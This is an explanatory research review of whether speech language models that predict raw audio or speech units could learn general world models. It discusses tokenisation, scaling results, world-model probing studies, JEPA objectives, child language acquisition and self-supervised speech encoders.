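# Could general world models emerge from predicting raw speech and audio?

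## What predicting raw audio involves and what counts as a world model

A speech language model is a neural network that predicts how a recording of speech continues, much as a text language model predicts the next piece of a sentence. Text models trained only to predict the next word can solve logic puzzles and write basic code, and researchers disagree about how they do it. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes two positions. Either the networks memorise a long list of correlations in the text, or they build world models, meaning internal representations of the things and processes behind the data, and use these to predict. A general world model would cover many domains. The question here is whether a network could acquire one from audio alone, with no text in its training.

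People usually take the idea seriously because of how children learn language. Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* that toddlers speak years before they read, and took this as proof in principle that a learner can acquire language without text. They also had practical motives, since most of the world's languages have no large body of writing, some have no settled spelling, and even English text leaves out nearly all of the intonation that carries part of a speaker's meaning. But children also see, touch and get answers back, so their example shows that text is unnecessary but leaves open whether sound is enough.

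The question also matters in practice because capability tests and legal thresholds on computing power were developed around text models, and both might miss an audio model that had acquired broad knowledge.

### One second of speech

A computer stores one second of speech as a list of air-pressure readings, called samples. Many speech datasets use 16,000 samples per second, and many newer systems use 24,000. The standard way to make such a list predictable comes from Lakhotia and colleagues, whose system is called generative spoken language modelling (GSLM).

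It starts with an encoder, a neural network that slides along the waveform and produces one vector for each short window. GSLM has versions with three different encoders. One of them, HuBERT, is trained to predict hidden stretches of audio without using transcripts. It produces a vector of 768 numbers every 20 milliseconds, so the second of speech becomes 50 vectors. A clustering algorithm called k-means then places a fixed number of centres (50, 100 or 200 in GSLM) among a large sample of vectors, and each vector is replaced by the number of its nearest centre. The second of speech is now a string of 50 integers, called speech units. GSLM merges immediate repeats, so that 7 7 7 31 31 becomes 7 31. A HuBERT unit typically covers one phone (a single speech sound, such as the "b" in "bit") or less, according to *Toward Joint Language Modeling for Speech Units and Text* (2023).

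A transformer, the architecture behind text models, then learns to continue the string. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, write the objective exactly as one would for text. The probability of a sequence of units u₁, …, uₙ is the product of the probabilities of each unit given the earlier ones, and training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)

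The formula has no terms for words, speakers or things. If the network learns about any of them, it is because doing so lowers L.

To make a continuation audible, GSLM passes the predicted units to a synthesiser, Tacotron 2. It produces a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each frequency band holds over time. A vocoder called WaveGlow then turns the spectrogram into a waveform.

Engineers train these parts separately, and the transformer receives only integers, so whatever the clustering discards is lost. Choosing how much to discard involves a trade-off. When Lakhotia and colleagues turned speech into HuBERT units and directly back into speech, finer clustering gave clearer sound. On one test set, the share of wrongly recognised phones fell from 11.5% with 50 units to 8.9% with 200. But the transformer became worse at telling real words such as "brick" from invented ones such as "blick",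 with its error rate rising from 31.3% with 100 units to 36.5% with 200. The extra acoustic detail seems to have made words harder to learn.

### How long the sequences get

The table compares common ways to represent speech. Its last column shows how much speech fits into 2,050 items, the most that the models Cuervo and Marxer trained can take into account at once (their context window).

| Representation | Items per second | Speech in a 2,050-item window |
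|---|---|---|
| Waveform samples | 24,000 | 0.09 seconds |
| Spectral frames | 80 | 26 seconds |
| HuBERT units, original version | 50 | 41 seconds |
| HuBERT units, later version | 25 | 82 seconds |
| Text tokens | about 4 | 8.5 minutes |

The text figure is a rule of thumb from *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, a 2026 Apple study by Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues. It assumes that conversation runs at about three words a second and that three words make about four tokens, the word fragments that text models read. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) reports a slightly lower measured average of 3.32 tokens a second over LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. The unit figures are upper limits, since merging repeats shortens the string. Cuervo and Marxer count 67 million units in the 960 hours of LibriSpeech,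 or about 19 a second instead of 25, presumably because they merged repeats too. For the same reason, the 61.44 seconds that *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* (2026) gives for GSLM's window of 3,072 units is best read as a minimum.

So the same sentence takes about six times as many prediction steps in the later HuBERT units as in text, twenty times as many in spectral frames, and six thousand times as many in samples. Every step requires computation, but more steps per sentence also mean that less speech fits in the model's window, which may matter more for a world model. Cuervo and Marxer estimate that their window holds roughly a dozen sentences, while the audiobooks they trained on have storylines that run over many pages. A network that processes 82 seconds at a time cannot learn that the man who pocketed the letter in one chapter is the man who burns it in the next, because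 the two events never appear in the same window.

Coarser units help, up to a point. The 25-a-second HuBERT comes from *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* (2023), which slowed the encoder with an extra layer, tried 25, 16.6 and 12.5 vectors a second, and got the best language modelling at 25 with 500 clusters. The models in *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data* (2024), which used a different tokeniser and included text in the training mix, kept improving as the rate fell to 12.5 units a second, but at 6.25 the loss of speech information outweighed the gain. Cuervo and Marxer merged common runs of units into longer symbols, as text tokenisers do with letters. This cut one 53,000-hour dataset from 3.74 to 2.11 billion symbols but appeared to make the models perform worse.

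### What "raw" can mean

The audio is hardly raw by the time it reaches GSLM's transformer. "Raw audio" can refer to several prediction targets, and what a network could learn depends on which one it predicts.

The most literal way to predict raw audio is to predict the next sample. *Neural audio codecs* (Volhejn, 2025), from the laboratory Kyutai, describes a transformer with 151 million parameters trained to do this on 1,000 hours of audiobooks, with each sample rounded to one of 256 levels. Its window of 2,048 samples covered 128 milliseconds, less than one word, and its output was babble in a voice that drifted. Generating ten seconds of audio took half an hour on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

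Spectral frames are a milder reduction. Ramapuram and colleagues describe each frame by the energy in 80 frequency bands, using a fixed calculation rather than a learned encoder. Their model is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. Given ten seconds of speech, it generates the next thirty seconds by starting from noise and refining it, rather than by predicting one frame after another.

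Codec tokens lie between frames and units. A neural codec is a network that compresses audio into discrete codes and rebuilds the sound from them, and its designers judge it mainly by the quality of the rebuilt sound. One code per moment rarely captures enough, so most codecs use residual quantisation, in which the first code gives a rough approximation and each later code encodes the remaining error. Kyutai's codec, Mimi, produces only 12.5 frames a second, but each frame can carry 32 codes, so a transformer that reads them one at a time has to process 400 tokens a second. Some newer systems use only one code per frame. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses a codec with one code per 600 samples, or 40 tokens a second, in a single stream that the model can treat like text.

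Volhejn's later experiments show how much it matters what the model predicts. With the same transformer architecture and 10,000 hours of audiobooks, a model predicting codes from a simple home-made codec produced the intonation of someone reading aloud but no intelligible words, while one predicting Mimi's codes produced word-like speech. Volhejn at first left out Mimi's first code, and adding it noticeably raised the share of real words. Kyutai trained this code, called a "semantic" token, to imitate the vectors of a self-supervised speech encoder rather than to help rebuild the sound. When Volhejn kept a recording's semantic tokens fixed and let the model fill in the rest, a different voice spoke the same words. These are impressions from listening to samples, not scores, but the improvement is clear.

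HuBERT units are similar to the semantic tokens and discard much of the detail in the audio. Volhejn's 256-level waveform takes 128,000 bits a second, while Lakhotia and colleagues measured 168 bits a second for units from 100 HuBERT clusters. The units preserve mostly what was said. *Flow-SLM* (2025) notes that a model that continues semantic tokens has no access to the acoustic information in its input. Such a model is unlikely to learn how a stairwell echoes, but it is far more likely than the sample-level model to learn that people climb stairs.

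### Models with and without text

Many systems that pass for textless owe something to text. Three kinds of speech language model need separating.

A speech-only model, such as GSLM, uses no text, either in its training data or in the training of its starting weights. A text-initialised model starts from the weights of a trained text model and then trains on speech. The best-known example is TWIST, described in *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models*; its larger versions started from the text model LLaMA. The later Llama-Mimi started from Llama-3. A speech-text model trains on both kinds of data, often interleaved so that some stretches of an utterance appear as speech units and others as text. Kyutai's conversational model Moshi instead generates a running text of what it is about to say alongside its audio.

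The literature often groups these models differently. *Flow-SLM* defines a "pure" speech language model as one trained without text. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough survey of the field, puts both GSLM and TWIST under "pure speech LM". *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) also counts TWIST as pure, while noting that its training began with text. Arora and colleagues sort models by whether they model speech alone or speech and text jointly, and TWIST's input and output are only speech. But this grouping hides whether a model was trained on text first, which is what matters for working out where its knowledge comes from. A network trained on a large part of the internet's text before any audio may already have learned about stairs from that text. Cuervo and Marxer keep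 the three groups apart when they compare results.

Even the strict category has unclear boundaries. A model trained without text can still use an encoder that learned from it. Whisper, a popular source of speech vectors, learned from transcripts, while HuBERT did not. The recordings may also derive from text. Of the 160,000 hours that Cuervo and Marxer assembled, 72,000 are computer-generated readings of short stories from a synthetic text corpus designed to teach common sense to language models. Their models were trained only on audio, but text-based systems helped produce some of it.

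### What would show a world model

"World model" has several meanings. In reinforcement learning, it often means a component that engineers deliberately build to forecast how a situation will change after an action. *Speech World Model* (Zhou, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a system that connects four modules in a causal graph, trains them partly on human labels, and feeds their results to a language model. The modules cover the context of an utterance, the speaker's mental state, the type of speech act and the underlying intent. Because people chose these variables in advance, the system provides no evidence about whether prediction alone would produce anything like them.

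Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that an experiment can check. Call the state of the world w. An observation process α turns it into data; for audio, α is the air, the room and the microphone. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into internal vectors. The network contains a world model if some simple function g of those vectors matches some simple description φ of the world:

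g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In practice, g is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from a network's internal vectors. One example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, although researchers had not trained the network to do this.

This alone is too easy to satisfy, so the three researchers add conditions. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read the same fact directly from the input. This condition is especially demanding for audio, because a waveform is a long series of readings of a single quantity. They cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens, which shows that if a deterministic system has n dimensions, then under mild assumptions 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity contain a faithful, if distorted, copy of its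 full state. Someone who finds the state of a vibrating string inside an audio network should therefore first check whether an equally simple function can read it from the waveform. The world model counts as emergent only if the required output does not already reveal the fact. It is causal if changing it inside the network changes the output accordingly. The sentiment neuron met this last condition, since the network wrote negative reviews when the neuron's value was fixed at zero and positive ones when it was fixed at one.

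They also allow for local world models, which operate on only part of the input, and suspect that people will find at most local models in general-purpose systems. If so, a "general" world model would in practice be a collection of local ones, and researchers would need to measure how much the collection covers.

In the cleanest demonstration, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 grid and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no board or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained network. Memorization cannot explain this, because the error rate on test games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed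 from the training data every game with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games.

The researchers then trained a two-layer probe on the network's internal vectors. It classified each square as empty, black or white with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% when the network was untrained. When they edited the vectors until the probe classified one square as a different colour, the network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

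Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represented the board in a simpler way. Linear probes had failed to classify discs as black or white, but they reached over 99% accuracy when the categories were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Adding a single vector was then enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board. Late in the game, however, the network often computed legal moves before it had computed the whole board, so it must also have used some other shortcut. The basic result is robust across architectures. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and found the board layout in all of them.

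A network can pass the probe test and still have a poor model of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. By the usual measures, the networks did very well. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

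Vafa and colleagues had reason to distrust such scores. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand discs deep, a program that picks columns without looking at the board makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because hardly any column is ever full. So they tested longer sequences in two ways. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination. The distinction test checks whether, when two routes end in different states, the network accepts the continuations that tell them apart. On compression, where a perfect score is 1, the shortest-route network got 0.10. A network trained on random wanderings got 0.50 and did very well on distinction. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the routes this second network generated, it contained streets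 with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

Because of this incoherence, the shortest-route network completed only 8% of its journeys validly when forced to take a random detour on 10% of turns, down from 99%. The network trained on random wanderings still completed nearly all of its journeys. Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games passed the new tests, while the one trained on championship games failed them.

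In both worlds, models trained on purposeful behaviour were less coherent than those trained on random behaviour, probably because experts and taxi drivers cover only a small part of what is possible. All recorded speech is purposeful, so an audio model may well face the same disadvantage, though two toy worlds are weak evidence for this.

Li and colleagues leave behaviour out of their definition because a lookup table could play perfect noughts and crosses without modelling anything, whereas Vafa and colleagues judge only behaviour. It seems wisest to require evidence from both a network's internals and its behaviour. For an audio network, that would mean showing that a probe can read facts about the world from its vectors, that editing those vectors changes its predictions in the right way, and that its predictions stay consistent over long sequences. Consistency will be hard to test for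 speech, because Vafa and colleagues' scores require a complete list of states and legal moves, which conversation doesn't have. A rough substitute would be to have two people tell the same events in different words and check whether the model predicts the same endings for both.

### Three worlds behind one recording

The "world" in a world model learned from audio could mean several things. Suppose a microphone in a kitchen records a woman calling out that the milk has boiled over. The audio samples depend most directly on physical things, namely her vocal tract, her distance from the microphone, the hard tiles and the hiss from the stove. They also depend on the sounds and words of English and its rules for combining them. Finally, they depend on what she is talking about, which includes the milk, the heat and the mess to be wiped up.

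An audio network could model any of these without the others, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next. If a probe can recover the size of the room from the network's activations, the network represents acoustics. If the network prefers grammatical sentences, it has some grasp of the language. Only something like expecting the next remark to be about a cloth rather than an umbrella would suggest that it knows about kitchens, and even that could come from learning which words often occur together.

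The prediction target influences what a network learns. Samples and spectral frames preserve the physical scene, which accounts for most of the difficulty of predicting them. HuBERT units remove much of the scene, leaving the language and, through it, the things people mention. Text models already learn from those two, so the physical scene is the only thing audio adds to transcripts. But a network that knew voices, rooms and English grammar perfectly would still have a narrow world model. To be general, the model would have to cover a good part of what speakers talk about, or the network would have to learn from many more kinds of sound than speech.

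## Three answers to the question and the arguments for each

Speech researchers disagree about whether a network could learn a general world model by predicting audio. Some think that speech already contains what the network needs and that the main obstacle is scale. Others think that the knowledge in speech models comes mostly from text and will continue to. A third group thinks the problem is the training objective, and that a network should predict an abstract description of the missing sound instead of the sound itself.

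These positions overlap, and some people hold more than one of them. Emmanuel Dupoux, a cognitive scientist in Paris who also works at Meta, co-wrote the paper that introduced GSLM and the one that introduced TWIST, which starts from a text model's weights. He and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik later wrote *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), which criticises learning from observation alone.

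### Audio is enough, given scale

GSLM started a research programme called textless NLP, meaning natural language processing without text. The argument for expecting its models to acquire knowledge is that speech carries language and language carries knowledge, so a network that keeps getting better at predicting speech must eventually learn both.

Part of the evidence that speech alone is enough to learn a language came from speech recognition. When Lakhotia and colleagues wrote, engineers could match the best recognisers of two years earlier with 5,000 times less transcribed speech, because encoders had learned so much from untranscribed audio. GSLM then produced English-sounding speech, with recognisable words and grammar that held together over short stretches. It had also learned how public-domain audiobooks open, though apparently not much about the subjects they cover. One sample began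 "chapter nineteen of the life of the upper part of the ocean" and drifted into a garbled version of the notice that volunteers read out in these recordings.

People talk about most of the things they write about, so a model could learn much of the same knowledge from speech. Lakhotia and colleagues expected podcasts, local radio, social audio apps and online games to supply the recordings. Speech also contains signals that a transcript leaves out. *textless-lib* (2022), a software library for this kind of research, lists intonation, laughter, yawning and the speaker's identity among them. *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2022) trained a network without text on 2,000 hours of conversation, with each speaker on a separate channel. The network generated both sides of a conversation at once, including laughter, and its turn-taking was more natural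 than that of a system that went through text. The timing of laughter and interruptions is evidence of how people deal with each other, and a text model's training data contains little of it.

The last step, from better prediction to knowledge, needs some mathematics. Cuervo and Marxer describe the loss of a speech language model with a formula that other researchers had developed for text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

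Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of speech units in training, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because speech is not perfectly predictable. Suppose a radio presenter says that the ferry from Dover is about to dock in Calais. A network that represents the route will give the units of "Calais" a higher probability than one that has learned only that a place name should come next. This lowers the average loss only slightly, because the sentence contains dozens of other units, but the reduction is part of the gap between L and E. As N and D grow and the easier reductions are used up, lowering the loss further requires small reductions like this one.

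Cuervo and Marxer provide some support for this. They trained more than 50 models and found that loss on held-out speech correlated strongly with the models' scores on grammar and on choosing the right ending for a story. They concluded that a speech-only model with the language proficiency of a text model is "achievable", though it might take up to a thousand times as much computing power. They also thought borrowing from text models was probably better for anyone who simply wants a good speech model. Speech-only training might still be useful for languages with little writing, if what a text model learns from English doesn't carry over to them.

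The ferry argument correctly describes what a nearly perfect predictor would have to represent, and something like it seems to have held for text. But it doesn't show how much a network of practical size will learn. Cuervo and Marxer's tests cover grammar and everyday common sense, and their largest model had 823 million parameters. A network could improve on both tests for a long time without learning specific facts, such as where the Dover ferry goes.

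### Text does the work

In their 2026 diffusion study, Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple give the fullest explanation of why learning from speech is so demanding. They argue that speech carries little information per second and varies greatly between speakers and recordings, and that no spoken collection is as dense in meaning as Wikipedia.

Variation matters because the loss covers everything in the prediction target. The word "water" has one spelling, but every recording of it differs in pitch, pace, accent and background noise, and errors in any of these raise the loss of a network that predicts spectral frames. Ramapuram and colleagues' measurements suggest that such a network learns to sound like a person well before it learns to make sense. Most scores for sound quality came close to those of real recordings with little computing power, while a measure of how closely the output's sequences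 of speech sounds matched real speech kept improving as computing power increased.

This explanation fits models that predict audio frames or samples better than it fits models that predict speech units. HuBERT units leave out most of the speaker's voice, yet language models trained on them also lag far behind text models, so acoustic variation is at most part of the problem.

The lack of a spoken Wikipedia may matter more. People in conversation rarely explain what both of them already know, and speech datasets built for training recognisers often consist of fragments too short to contain a cause and its effect. To test whether better material helps, Cuervo and Marxer trained some models on audiobooks and others on the same amount of computer-read short stories. The models trained on short stories were better at picking story endings at every model size, even when a different voice read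 the test. So the content of the recordings matters as well as the amount. However, the stories came from a synthetic text corpus, so the improvement still depended on text.

Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple also tested scale, training a model with 16 billion parameters on tens of millions of hours of conversation. Given five minutes of context, the model generated one more minute. It produced emotional speech in several voices and languages but could not stay coherent for long. They concluded that scaling speech-only models further is impractical with current computing budgets and data, unless researchers find a better representation or modelling method, or combine speech with text. The model lost coherence despite some indirect help from text, since it received its context through the encoder of Whisper, which learned from transcripts. However, the experiment tested diffusion over spectral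 frames, and a model of that size trained on speech units might do better.

Many of the people who build speech models have already switched to models that also use text. Yossi Adi, who co-wrote the GSLM paper, went on to work on TWIST and on interleaved speech-text models. Ju-Chieh Chou, Jiawei Zhou and Karen Livescu argue in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* that text is a better target for learning the content of speech. Their model continues a spoken prompt one word at a time, predicting each word as text before generating its audio. They transcribed the continuations and measured their perplexity, which is how poorly a separate text model predicts them (lower is better). Predicting text first cut perplexity from 151.7 to 58.9 with the same model size and data. When they also trained the model to match the word predictions of a frozen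 text model, it completed more factual statements correctly.

The baseline in that comparison predicted only speech, but all the models started from the weights of Qwen3, a text model. So the experiment shows that using text during speech training helps even when a model has already learned from text, but it can't show how far a network would get without any text.

Low density, variation and poor material all make knowledge harder to extract from speech, but none of them means that the knowledge is missing. If learning from speech took a thousand times as much data and compute as learning from text, a company building a voice assistant would have enough reason to reject the approach. That would rule out world models emerging from speech in principle only if the world ran out of useful recordings first.

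### Predicting the signal is the wrong objective

LeCun's objection applies to any network that has to reproduce its input in detail. In a recording of rain on a tin roof, nobody can predict when each drop will land, so a network that predicts samples makes errors on every drop, however well it models rain. If the network only had to predict a description, such as heavy rain on metal, it could ignore the individual drops and use its capacity for things that can be predicted, such as the rain easing off.

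The difficulty is getting descriptions without having people write them. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) use the output of an encoder as the description, and train that encoder together with the predictor. Researchers first developed them for images and video. Dupoux and colleagues contrast them with world models that generate pixels, and cite work in which the video version modelled physics better and adapted quickly to robotics.

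*A-JEPA* (2023) brought the method to sound, and Tuncay, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-JEPA*, built a simpler version from scratch. Theirs turns a ten-second clip into a spectrogram and cuts it into 128 square patches. It then hides between 40% and 60% of the patches at random. One encoder processes the visible patches, and a small predictor network uses the result to guess a vector for each hidden patch. A second encoder, the target encoder, processes the whole clip and provides the correct vectors. With M as the set of hidden patches, ĉⱼ as the guess for patch j and tⱼ as the target, training minimises

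L = (1/|M|) Σ ‖ĉⱼ − tⱼ‖², summed over the patches j in M

This loss has an obvious loophole. If both encoders produced the same vector for every sound, all guesses would be perfect and the network would have learned nothing. To avoid this, the training procedure never adjusts the target encoder to reduce the loss. Its weights θ_tgt instead follow those of the first encoder, θ_ctx, as a slow moving average:

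θ_tgt ← τ θ_tgt + (1 − τ) θ_ctx

Tuncay and colleagues trained Audio-JEPA on 5,338 hours of clips from AudioSet, a collection of everyday sounds, music and speech. They compared it with two encoders from speech research, wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec. In one test, they classified each clip using the labels of the clips with the most similar vectors. Audio-JEPA did best at recognising musical genres, scoring 0.45 on one dataset against 0.30 for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.11 for data2vec. It was very poor at recognising short spoken commands, scoring 0.04 against 0.21 for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.85 for data2vec.

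The training audio probably explains the gap between results on music and on words better than the choice to predict abstractions does. Data2vec also predicts the vectors of a slowly updated copy of itself, and it easily won the spoken-command test. The standard version of wav2vec 2.0, for instance, learned from 960 hours of audiobooks. Audio-JEPA's lead on music and environmental sounds also mostly vanished when Tuncay and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the vectors instead of comparing them directly. They attribute this to the objective, which does not guarantee that a linear classifier can separate the categories. This complicates the search for world models, because the usual test relies on simple probes.

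Speech research has long followed part of LeCun's advice. HuBERT learns by predicting which cluster a hidden stretch of audio belongs to, without rebuilding the waveform, so GSLM's language model already predicts something fairly abstract. Researchers still disagree about whether discrete units that each cover a fraction of a syllable are abstract enough. Results from the audio versions of JEPA have not settled this. Tuncay and colleagues reported results on 20 datasets, covering tasks such as identifying speakers, instruments and languages, but none of the datasets tests whether a network can follow a story or complete a fact.

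Dupoux and colleagues also make a more basic criticism, which would apply to JEPA as well. They class GSLM and HuBERT with methods that learn purely by observation, and argue that such methods rely on people to choose the data and design the prediction task, produce representations unconnected to anything the learner can do, and have difficulty telling causes from correlations. A network trained on recordings of thousands of kitchens may predict a click after a kettle boils, but it cannot press the switch to find out which event causes the other.

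This is a good reason to doubt that listening alone produces a full understanding of causes. It is a weaker argument against audio in particular, because text models also start by passively observing data and have still acquired broad knowledge.

### What a child hears and what else a child has

Children are the main reason to think that text is unnecessary, so it matters how closely a network's situation resembles theirs. *BabySLM* (Lavechin, Sy and colleagues, 2023) reports estimates that children learning American English hear between 300 and 1,000 hours of speech a year. By the age of three, a child at the top of that range has heard about 3,000 hours, knows many words and can hold a simple conversation.

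Ramapuram and colleagues put current speech-only models at the level of a three- to four-year-old on tests of words, grammar and meaning, but the models need far more speech than a child does to reach that level. A child who hears 1,000 hours of speech a year would take 160 years to hear the collection that Cuervo and Marxer assembled, and 7,000 years to hear the seven million hours that Apple selected for its scaling experiments.

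The kind of speech also differs. Audiobooks contain clear, uninterrupted sentences from one reader at a time. To find out what children hear instead, researchers put a small recorder in a child's pocket and leave it running for a day. *Reverse Engineering Language Acquisition with Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings* (Lavechin, de Seyssel and colleagues) proposes training artificial learners on these recordings. If a network learned language from them, that would show that such input is enough for at least one kind of learner.

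BabySLM tests this with vocabulary that suits children. In one task, a model receives recordings of a real word and an invented one, such as "cookie" and "kootie", and should give the real word a higher probability. In the other, it should give "the good mom" a higher probability than "the mom good", and do the same for similar pairs across six areas of grammar. Guessing would score about 50% on both. The speech-only model, STELA, combines an encoder and clustering with an LSTM, an older and less powerful kind of network than a transformer. The table compares it with models that received the same kind of language as text.

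| What the model received | Source | Hours of speech | Real words | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Recorders worn by children | 1,024 | 49.5% | 50.3% |
| Audio | Parents and children at home | 128 | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Phonemes (the language's distinct sounds, as symbols) | Same home recordings | 128 | 75.4% | 55.1% |
| Written words | Same home recordings | 128 | not tested | 65.1% |
| Written words, with a transformer | Transcripts of speech to children | about 533 | not tested | 70.4% |

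After training on 1,024 hours of recordings of what children actually hear, STELA had learned no measurable vocabulary or grammar. The same model trained on 1,024 hours of audiobooks became much better at recognising words, but its grammar score was still only 52.8%. With the amount of audio equal, the difference must come from the recordings. The speech around children is often distant, mumbled or covered by other noise. Lavechin and colleagues suspect that STELA's units captured too much of that noise for the language model to find words in them. The test may also have been unfair, because it used clean synthetic voices unlike anything in the training recordings. But infants handle the same change in laboratory tests, so Lavechin and colleagues count it as part of the task.

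A model given the home recordings as phonemes began to recognise words after about 16 hours, or 150,000 words of speech, and improved by a similar amount with each further doubling of the data. The 128 hours of recordings therefore contained enough language to learn some words from, and the speech-only model's difficulty was in getting from the sound to something like phonemes.

Babies make that step in their first year. Newborns can tell apart sounds from many languages, but between six and twelve months they get better at the distinctions their own language uses and worse at others. *Modeling early phonetic acquisition from child-centered audio data* (2024) tested whether a simple prediction algorithm would show the same change. It did when trained on audiobooks. With child-centred recordings, it did so only after the researchers added biases that limited learning to speech and filtered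 out differences in speaker, pitch and room. They argue that infants plausibly have such biases too, given what is known about infants and other animals. However, *Input matters in the modeling of early phonetic learning* reports that more realistic input brought another model's learning closer to that observed in infants.

These results are less discouraging for audio than the failure in the table suggests. An engineer can add a filter for speech and train a network to ignore the sound of the room without giving it vision or a body. Larger encoders have also begun to handle the noise better. *BabyHuBERT* (2025) describes one trained on 13,164 hours of child-centred recordings in more than 40 languages. When identifying which type of speaker was talking, such as a child or an adult, it scored 66.9%, compared with 69.8% for human annotators. *BabAR* (2026), a study of speech sounds produced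 by young children, reports only one other known encoder trained on such recordings. Since neither encoder is a language model, the natural next experiment is to train a modern language model on their units. STELA's result is little evidence of what a transformer with ten times the data would do.

Even a perfect recording would leave out much of what a child learns from. When a father says "careful, that's hot" as a toddler reaches for a pan, the toddler sees the pan and the steam, notices the father looking at them, and may touch the metal. A recording would contain only the three words and perhaps a cry. Dupoux and colleagues list several of children's other advantages. Newborns turn towards faces and speech, and infants pay most attention to sights that are neither too simple nor too complicated, so they partly choose what they learn from. Children learn more readily when an adult signals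 that something is worth learning, and they take account of how trustworthy the adult is. They also start with a brain that evolution has already organised, whereas GSLM's language model started from random weights.

A network that has only the sound might or might not make up for all this by training on more hours of audio. Even the child's success is mostly in learning language. Three-year-olds understand a lot about cups, dogs and grandparents, but they learn most of their general knowledge later, much of it at school and from books.

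### Where the answers disagree

The arguments lead to different predictions, and experiments can check some of them, including those about what a speech-only network represents. If scale is enough, probes should find more of what speakers mean, beyond the sounds and words they use, as the loss falls. If text is needed, probes should find mainly sounds, voices and some grammar until text is added to the training. If LeCun is right, then of two networks trained on the same recordings, the one that predicts abstract vectors should represent events and objects better than the one that reproduces the signal.

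Everyone expects more computing power to help, but they disagree about how quickly performance would improve and whether it would level off. The case for scale depends on steady improvement over several more orders of magnitude. Ramapuram and colleagues fitted curves that suggest some scores for the content of speech would level off below those of real recordings however much computing power is used, although they warn that this depends on having chosen the right formula. A plateau would be less damaging to LeCun's position, because he attributes the limit to the training objective and not to sound.

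The source of the knowledge is harder to establish because text gets into speech models through starting weights, encoders and synthetic recordings. The most direct test would be to train two networks with the same architecture on the same human speech, one from random weights and one from a text model's weights, and test whether each can complete spoken facts. If only the network with text weights could do it, the knowledge would have come from text. If the other network gradually caught up as the hours of speech increased, text would only have sped up the learning.

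The positions differ most over sounds other than speech. Textless NLP researchers value laughter and intonation but have mostly treated traffic, footsteps and kitchen noise as interference, and those who rely on text have even less reason to keep these sounds. For someone who wants a network to model events, the sound of a door slamming is as good evidence as a sentence about it. If a network can learn a lot from such sounds, a speech-only model could learn things about the physical world that nobody has written down. Otherwise, it can at best match a text model while using more compute and recognizing tone better.

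## What speech encoders trained without labels represent

Much of what researchers know about the internals of networks trained only on speech comes from studying encoders. An encoder trained without transcripts keeps whatever information helps with its training task, so what it represents depends on the details of that task.

### How the encoders learn

In contrastive prediction, a network picks the right answer from a set of candidates. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced a version called CPC. One network turns the waveform into a series of vectors, and a second condenses everything up to the present into a single context vector. The model uses this context vector to predict the vector a few steps ahead, and is trained to score the true future vector above a set of wrong ones. Doing this well requires the context vector to carry information about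 what comes next.

*wav2vec 2.0* (2020) kept the choice among candidates but hid stretches in the middle of a recording instead of predicting the future. Its first layers produce one vector every 20 milliseconds. Training blanks out runs of ten vectors, about a fifth of a second, and a transformer uses the sound on both sides to fill each gap. The candidates come from a codebook that the network learns at the same time, with 102,400 possible entries according to *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024). If cₜ is the transformer's output at a hidden moment t and qₜ is the true codebook entry, the loss is

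Lₜ = −log [ exp(sim(cₜ, qₜ)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(cₜ, q)/κ) ]

where the sum runs over all candidates q, including the true one. The function sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and κ is a constant. A further term pushes the network to use the whole codebook.

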